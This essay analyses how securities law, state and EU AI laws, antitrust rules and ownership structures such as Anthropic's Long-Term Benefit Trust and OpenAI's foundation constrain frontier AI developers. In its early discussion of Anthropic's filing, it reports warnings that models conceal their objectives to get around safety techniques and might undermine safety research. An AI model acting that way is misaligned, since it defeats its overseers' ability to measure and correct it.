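Securities law already requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the main risks to its business in a registration document. Buyers can sue if the document leaves out something important or gets it wrong, and they don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. This makes the document riskier for a company than almost anything else it publishes.

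On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic presents safety as part of its identity. The company tells investors that its status as a public benefit corporation is consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility", and that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The cover also carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the document is accurate.

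The risk section is much darker. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that it takes up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages and warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic says its models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It adds that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure their alignment as a result. It also warns that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe. The nonprofits quoted a version of this insurance warning in their complaint two weeks later.

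Nolan called these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company about to go public. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought it played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. He also complained that Anthropic seemed to be hiding how much it would sacrifice for safety. Both descriptions can be right, because the warnings are extraordinary for a share offering but milder than what Anthropic's own staff say in public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. That criticism is fair, but it applies to the law as much as to Anthropic, because a prospectus exists to tell investors how they might lose money.

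These warnings also protect Anthropic. If a model causes a disaster and the share price collapses, investors will struggle to argue that the company hid a danger it had described at length. Courts are reluctant to treat an optimistic forecast as misleading when it came with specific warnings. Congress added further protection for forecasts in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so this protection will help Anthropic mainly in its later reports. A warning that a catastrophe "could" happen is true whether the chance is one in a million or one in four, so it can protect the company while giving buyers little information.

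The protection weakens if a company describes something as a possibility after it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, which had pointed them to general warnings about privacy problems after discovering a specific one. This may help explain why Anthropic revised its warning about faster research twice in about two weeks, finally announcing that it had met its threshold. Anthropic may also have had new evidence, but the law gave it a strong reason to update the warning promptly.

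Boeing agreed in 2022 to pay $200 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. After one of the planes crashed in Indonesia in 2018, Boeing said the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, Boeing already knew that the plane's flight-control software posed a continuing safety problem and had begun to redesign it. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia a few months later. The SEC could prove its case from Boeing's internal records, but its case covered only the harm to investors, and the 346 deaths were left to other courts. If an AI failure killed people without hurting the developer's share price, investors would have little to sue over.

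### Turning a published framework into a duty

Three recent sets of rules apply directly to safety frameworks. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

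| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the company must publish** | Its framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries, where these help to reduce risk; the EU's AI Office gets the full framework |
| **Whether it can weaken its framework** | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but it must tell the AI Office, which can demand stronger safeguards |
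| **Who enforces it** | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new office that oversees developers | The AI Office |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 targets decoupling, the gap between what a company says and what it does. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must follow the framework it publishes. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards and its use of outside evaluators, but the law doesn't set the thresholds. xAI's rule that a model must lie less than half the time under pressure could satisfy the law as easily as a strict rule.

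A duty to follow a framework also gives companies a reason to write a vague one. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without the safeguards its framework required for models with high cybersecurity ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Clearer wording would have made that defence harder.

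SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban is the closest American law comes to an AI safety version of the FTC's Green Guides. It will be difficult to enforce against wording like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2". METR criticised that wording, but the company could plausibly say it wrote it in good faith.

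None of these rules would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its unilateral pause commitment. California would have required an explanation, which Anthropic published anyway. The American fines are also tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share offering, more than 80,000 times the largest Californian fine for a single violation. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could face an EU fine of $1.5 billion, which is far more likely to deter it.

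The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The ban would have set a minimum standard that no company could rewrite, but courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable when experts had no agreed way to measure them.

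The EU's rules come closest to a minimum standard. Under the code, a developer must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and must not release a model that exceeds it. The developer makes the first judgment, but the AI Office can reject it and, under the AI Act, order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The office has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so it is too early to say how it will use that power.

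### Federal law as a floor or a ceiling

Congress could set a single national rule, either as a minimum that California could still exceed or as a maximum for every state, as the organic rules did for private certifiers. Companies reasonably object to following fifty different laws. But a maximum would prevent states from responding if the national standard turned out to be weak, and a company that wanted weaker rules would have to persuade only one legislature.

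In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although a presidential order can't repeal them. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The following month, Transformer reported that none of the three leading proposals for regulating frontier AI would override stronger state laws, whereas the draft Anthropic had circulated would. None of the three has passed.

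The wording of an override would also affect suits like Florida's. Federal law has long stopped states from imposing their own smoking-and-health rules on cigarette advertising, and Philip Morris argued that this protected it from suits by smokers who said it had deceived them about "light" cigarettes. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), the Supreme Court rejected this argument 5–4 because the smokers relied on a general duty not to deceive. A federal AI law could preserve that duty in one sentence, or end it with a broad ban on state laws "relating to" AI safety.

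### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

A law is also the safest way to bind several companies at once, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement that harmed customers.

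The subscribers have to prove that the companies actually agreed. Similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of that, particularly if none of their companies slows down. The companies may also jointly ask the government to limit the pace of AI development, because antitrust law generally doesn't apply to lobbying, even for a rule that would reduce competition. A private agreement to delay models would be much riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because low prices might lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that engineers could not justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies might face less legal risk if they agreed on common tests rather than release dates, since courts are more tolerant of technical standards.

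Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss safety with each other, while Altman has said that safety work doesn't have to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

A case involving European carmakers is a good reason to be careful with exemptions. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies had held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust for more than five years and used them to agree not to clean it better than the law required. AI companies could similarly use talks about safety to agree on how little each of them has to do. An exemption that required them to publish their agreements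 and let a regulator attend the meetings would make this harder.

Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone. Anthropic needed no antitrust waiver for the pause commitment it dropped in February, but the industry-wide pacing it now prefers would probably require a waiver or a law.

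## Whether ownership structures can protect a mission

A company can slow down alone only if the people who control it want to and nobody can overrule them. Some companies try to ensure this in advance with a mission lock, a legal or ownership arrangement meant to stop owners or managers from abandoning a stated purpose.

Investors may try to replace directors who give up profit for the mission. A buyer may promise to respect it and later lose interest. Founders may change their minds, or leave their shares to people who never cared about the mission. Directors with the legal right to stop a decision can't use it if they hear about the decision too late. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when the company released ChatGPT in November 2022, has said the board learned of the release from Twitter.

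### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's commercial arm. Delaware law requires the directors of each to balance investors' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

This mostly permits directors to give up profit for the public benefit, because investors will find it hard to sue them for doing so. But the law doesn't tell directors how much weight to give each interest, and courts will generally accept any balance struck by informed directors with no personal stake, unless no sensible person would have chosen it.

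Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million bought little more than a millionth of the company, so many investors qualify. Someone harmed by a Claude model doesn't qualify unless they own that many shares. The law therefore leaves enforcement to the people most likely to lose money if the company puts its purpose first. Since 2020, a simple majority of votes has also been enough to give up the status, unless a company's charter requires more.

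### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, has tested a mission lock for longer than any of today's leading AI companies has existed. In April 2000 it agreed to sell itself to Unilever for $326 million. The law professors Antony Page and Robert Katz argued in 2012 that, contrary to a common belief, the law did not force its directors to take the highest offer. The founders and their allies held shares with extra votes, the company's charitable foundation could veto a merger, and Vermont had recently passed a law allowing directors to consider employees and the community. These defences were strong, but the directors chose not to rely on them.

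Instead, they negotiated a new one. Ben & Jerry's kept its own board, and Unilever could appoint only a minority of its members. The independent directors chose their own successors, so Unilever couldn't replace them as they retired. The agreement gave this board primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity. Unilever got primary responsibility for finance and operations and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board.

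The arrangement worked fairly well for about twenty years, and Ben & Jerry's kept campaigning on subjects that most food companies avoid. But the agreement assumed that a decision would be about either the mission or operations. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The board saw this as a human rights decision, but it was also a decision about where to sell a product. Several American states, including Arizona and New Jersey, sold Unilever investments in response. The announcement also started a quarrel by promising that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, said the board had not approved that promise.

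In June 2022 Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to its local licensee, who would keep selling in the West Bank. The Ben & Jerry's board sued within a week. Unilever replied that the deal had already closed and could not be undone. In August a federal judge refused to block the sale, finding that Ben & Jerry's had not shown irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December, and the sale stood.

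Ben & Jerry's filed a second lawsuit in November 2024, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement by stopping it from speaking in support of Palestinian refugees. It later accused Unilever of blocking a post that criticised President Trump. In March 2025 it also alleged that Unilever had decided to remove Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, because he supported the social mission, and without the consultation the 2000 agreement required. Unilever denied acting improperly. Jerry Greenfield, one of the two founders, resigned in September, saying the independence they had negotiated was gone.

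Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which began trading in December 2025. Magnum had already declared Mittal, a Ben & Jerry's director, unfit to serve, citing an audit of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, where she was a trustee. She called the audit a manufactured inquiry meant to discredit her. Days after the separation, Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on board terms, which removed Mittal and two other long-serving directors. Term limits are normal good practice, and an audit may find real faults. Still, by the start of 2026 the parent company had changed the membership rules of the board meant to restrain it.

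Unlike most advisory boards, Ben & Jerry's independent board had a written mandate and was willing to go to court. It lost influence because Unilever controlled the chief executive, the money and the timing. Unilever had already sold the Israeli business before the board could get a court hearing.

### Patagonia gives its votes to a trust

Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, adopted an ownership structure without a parent company. In September 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave away the whole business, then worth about $3 billion. All the voting shares, 2% of the total, went to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98% went to the Holdfast Collective, a group of nonprofits that receives whatever profit the company doesn't reinvest and spends it on protecting nature.

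A purpose trust exists to serve an aim instead of named people, so it has no heirs who could agree to sell the company and share the proceeds. Nobody can buy control of Patagonia unless the trust agrees, and no outside investor has shares to vote. This design is much stronger than a subsidiary's board with a contract, but it has barely been tested. The founding family and its advisers guide the trust, so it has not yet had to restrain managers the family didn't choose or last into a generation that never knew Chouinard. The nonprofits also depend on the dividends, so even this structure creates an incentive to protect sales.

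Foundations have controlled large Danish companies for much longer. Steen Thomsen and colleagues (2018) found that foundation-owned companies survived longer than others and replaced their managers less often. This is good for stability, but less encouraging for anyone who hopes a foundation will overrule a chief executive. Foundations do sometimes intervene. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which holds most of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk, forced out the chair and six other directors in a dispute over how fast the company should change after losing ground in the market for obesity drugs. This showed that the foundation could use its votes, but the dispute was about commercial performance.

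### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has divided control among a trust, its founders and, on a few matters, its employees. Its filing for the share offering sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Public investors and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| **N** | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
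| **F** (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes, including the election of three directors | No |
| **T** (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| **E** | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

The trust is the oldest of the special arrangements. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as Anthropic's main addition to the public benefit corporation, with trustees who could elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors who would properly balance profit and purpose when a decision had consequences far beyond Anthropic. The trust's five members have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms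 and choose their own successors, much as Ben & Jerry's independent directors did.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' share would give Anthropic's leaders extra votes for the first time, to insulate them from outside shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the seven own roughly a tenth of the company. If they give away 80% of that, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% and still cast 50.1% of the general votes. New share sales can't dilute that voting power. If most of the founders can't agree, the votes from their share are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer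 than three of them as members for 90 days.

After that, the trust becomes much more powerful because no founder bloc will elect the other directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

For now, the trust's control of the board is weaker than its four seats out of seven suggest. The trust elects three of those directors freely, but it needs the fourth, "designated" director for a majority. When the trust nominates that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网科技. Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors there, but KSL notes that Anthropic is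 exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

There may be other ways around the trust. Before the offering, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Lawyers who described the design called this a failsafe for shareholders. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Days before the October filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. The new structure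 is harder to alter, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*, reports that changing it requires substantial agreement from several parties. But for three years Anthropic cited the trust as a safeguard while outsiders could not read the terms on which shareholders could remove it.

### A disputed release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model on a Monday. On the Wednesday before, a tester finds that the model will sometimes help with a dangerous virus if the user spreads the questions over several conversations. The company's filters catch nine attempts in ten. A competitor has just announced a similar model. Dario Amodei thinks the filters are good enough, but the head of testing disagrees.

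Amodei and a fellow founder, who runs Anthropic's safety policy, would normally make this decision without the board or the trust. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who studies AI, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring managers to defer to the board about such a release. The trust can't give the order itself, because the filing denies trustees any authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The charter that loops read in October required Anthropic to warn the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but selling customers access to a model is not the same as transferring it.

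The head of testing might therefore have to bypass Amodei. The obvious directors to call are Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who make up the board's safety and risk committee and were both chosen by the trust. If they got the board to meet on Friday, the vote could still split three to three, because in late October the board had only six directors. One of the four seats the trust fills had been empty since May. Under the October charter, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest, so Amodei could have the deciding vote on his own decision.

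If the trust had filled the seat, its four directors could stop the release by four votes to three. If the designated director sided with Amodei, the trustees could try to replace that director, but the nominating committee could refuse and call an employee vote, which would take much longer than a weekend. By then customers would have had the model for weeks. Anthropic could withdraw it, as it did with Fable in June, but it could not take back instructions someone had already copied.

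Nobody knows how the employees would vote. Some have criticised the company in public, but they also own a lot of stock whose value might depend on the release. The founders' 50.1% would not affect the vote, because shareholders don't vote on models. It would matter if the dispute became a fight over who runs the company, since the trust's directors could dismiss Amodei as chief executive but could not remove him from the board.

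This structure seems much better suited to slow decisions, such as choosing Amodei's successor or refusing a takeover, than to a disputed launch. Requiring that the safety committee see the test results a week before any major release would probably help the head of testing more than another class of shares would. The trustees could also announce in advance what would make them resign, as Leon Sullivan did, because that threat would work within a weekend.

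### OpenAI's foundation

On paper, OpenAI's structure gives a charity more power. In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all its directors. In an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the right to halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On safety questions, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

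In the hypothetical dispute, OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate would make the first decision, as at Anthropic, but the head of testing could take the matter to the committee, which can reverse the decision without replacing a director or winning an employee vote. Outsiders also have more power to enforce OpenAI's arrangement. State attorneys general supervise charities and can take them to court, whereas those who can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement are the company and groups of its long-standing shareholders.

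Many of the same people sit on both boards, which weakens the structure. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has partly addressed the overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and left it in 2024.

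OpenAI also provides the only public example of an oversight body at either company overruling its management. On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not a worry about safety, so the episode doesn't show how a board would fare if it objected to a particular model. It does show that employees can defeat a board even when it has a clear legal right to act. Those employees were about to sell some of their shares at a high price. Anthropic has gone further and given its employees a formal vote.

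Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's safety committee is publicly known to have stopped a release, and there is no public sign that the trust opposed the removal of Anthropic's pause commitment in February. But a body that persuades quietly would leave the same public record as one that never objects, and companies sometimes delay models without saying who asked them to. The trustees could clear up some of this without revealing secrets by publishing each year how many times they or their directors asked for a delay and how many times they got one.

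### Safety, founders or good governance

Anthropic argues, plausibly, that without its ownership structure, investors would push it to take risks with other people's lives. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon in February while it was still private, and a listed company with ordinary shares might have faced angry shareholders. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes the filing's warning that the structure may lead to decisions that hurt the share price. Amazon and Google, which might have the most to gain from faster releases, mainly hold non-voting shares. The founders' pledge to give away most of their stock also makes it harder to argue that they kept control to get rich.

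But founders of technology companies like to keep control whether or not they care about safety. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Investors also don't always want more risk. Shareholder activists spent years trying to raise the issue of children's safety at Meta's annual meetings. Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes, resisted them until it settled with the states in August. Shielding founders from investors lets the founders pursue whatever they want, so if Anthropic's founders became less careful, Class A shareholders who objected could not outvote them.

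The trust is supposed to cover that possibility, so it matters who the trustees are. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health charity. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported the fourth appointment in October. The fifth seat was empty at the time of the filing. Anthropic's description of the trust lists AI safety first among the expertise it wants, but none of these four built a career in it. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

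That description is fair but not necessarily damning. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and someone who managed a banking crisis may be better at judging whether an executive is fooling himself than a specialist who has spent years in the same circles as Anthropic's staff. But a good-governance trustee will tend to ask whether managers followed a sensible process. In the disputed release they did. The tester found the fault, and the managers discussed it and weighed the filters against the competition. Somebody still has to decide whether one dangerous answer in ten attempts is too many, and a trustee who has never thought hard about that will be inclined to trust Amodei.

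Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and noted that the founders had helped pick the first trustees. The gamble is still mostly on the founders' character. As long as they stay and agree with one another, the structure mainly protects their judgment, and people who trust that judgment will think the structure protects safety too.

No share class protects Anthropic from its customers and suppliers. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it had before the offering. Anthropic has to sell a great deal of AI to pay for that, whoever controls the votes. Patagonia could shrink for a year and disappoint only the nonprofits that depend on its dividends, but if Anthropic held back its best model for a year, it would still owe its suppliers for the computers. Some of the largest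 suppliers are also partners whose shares carry no vote.
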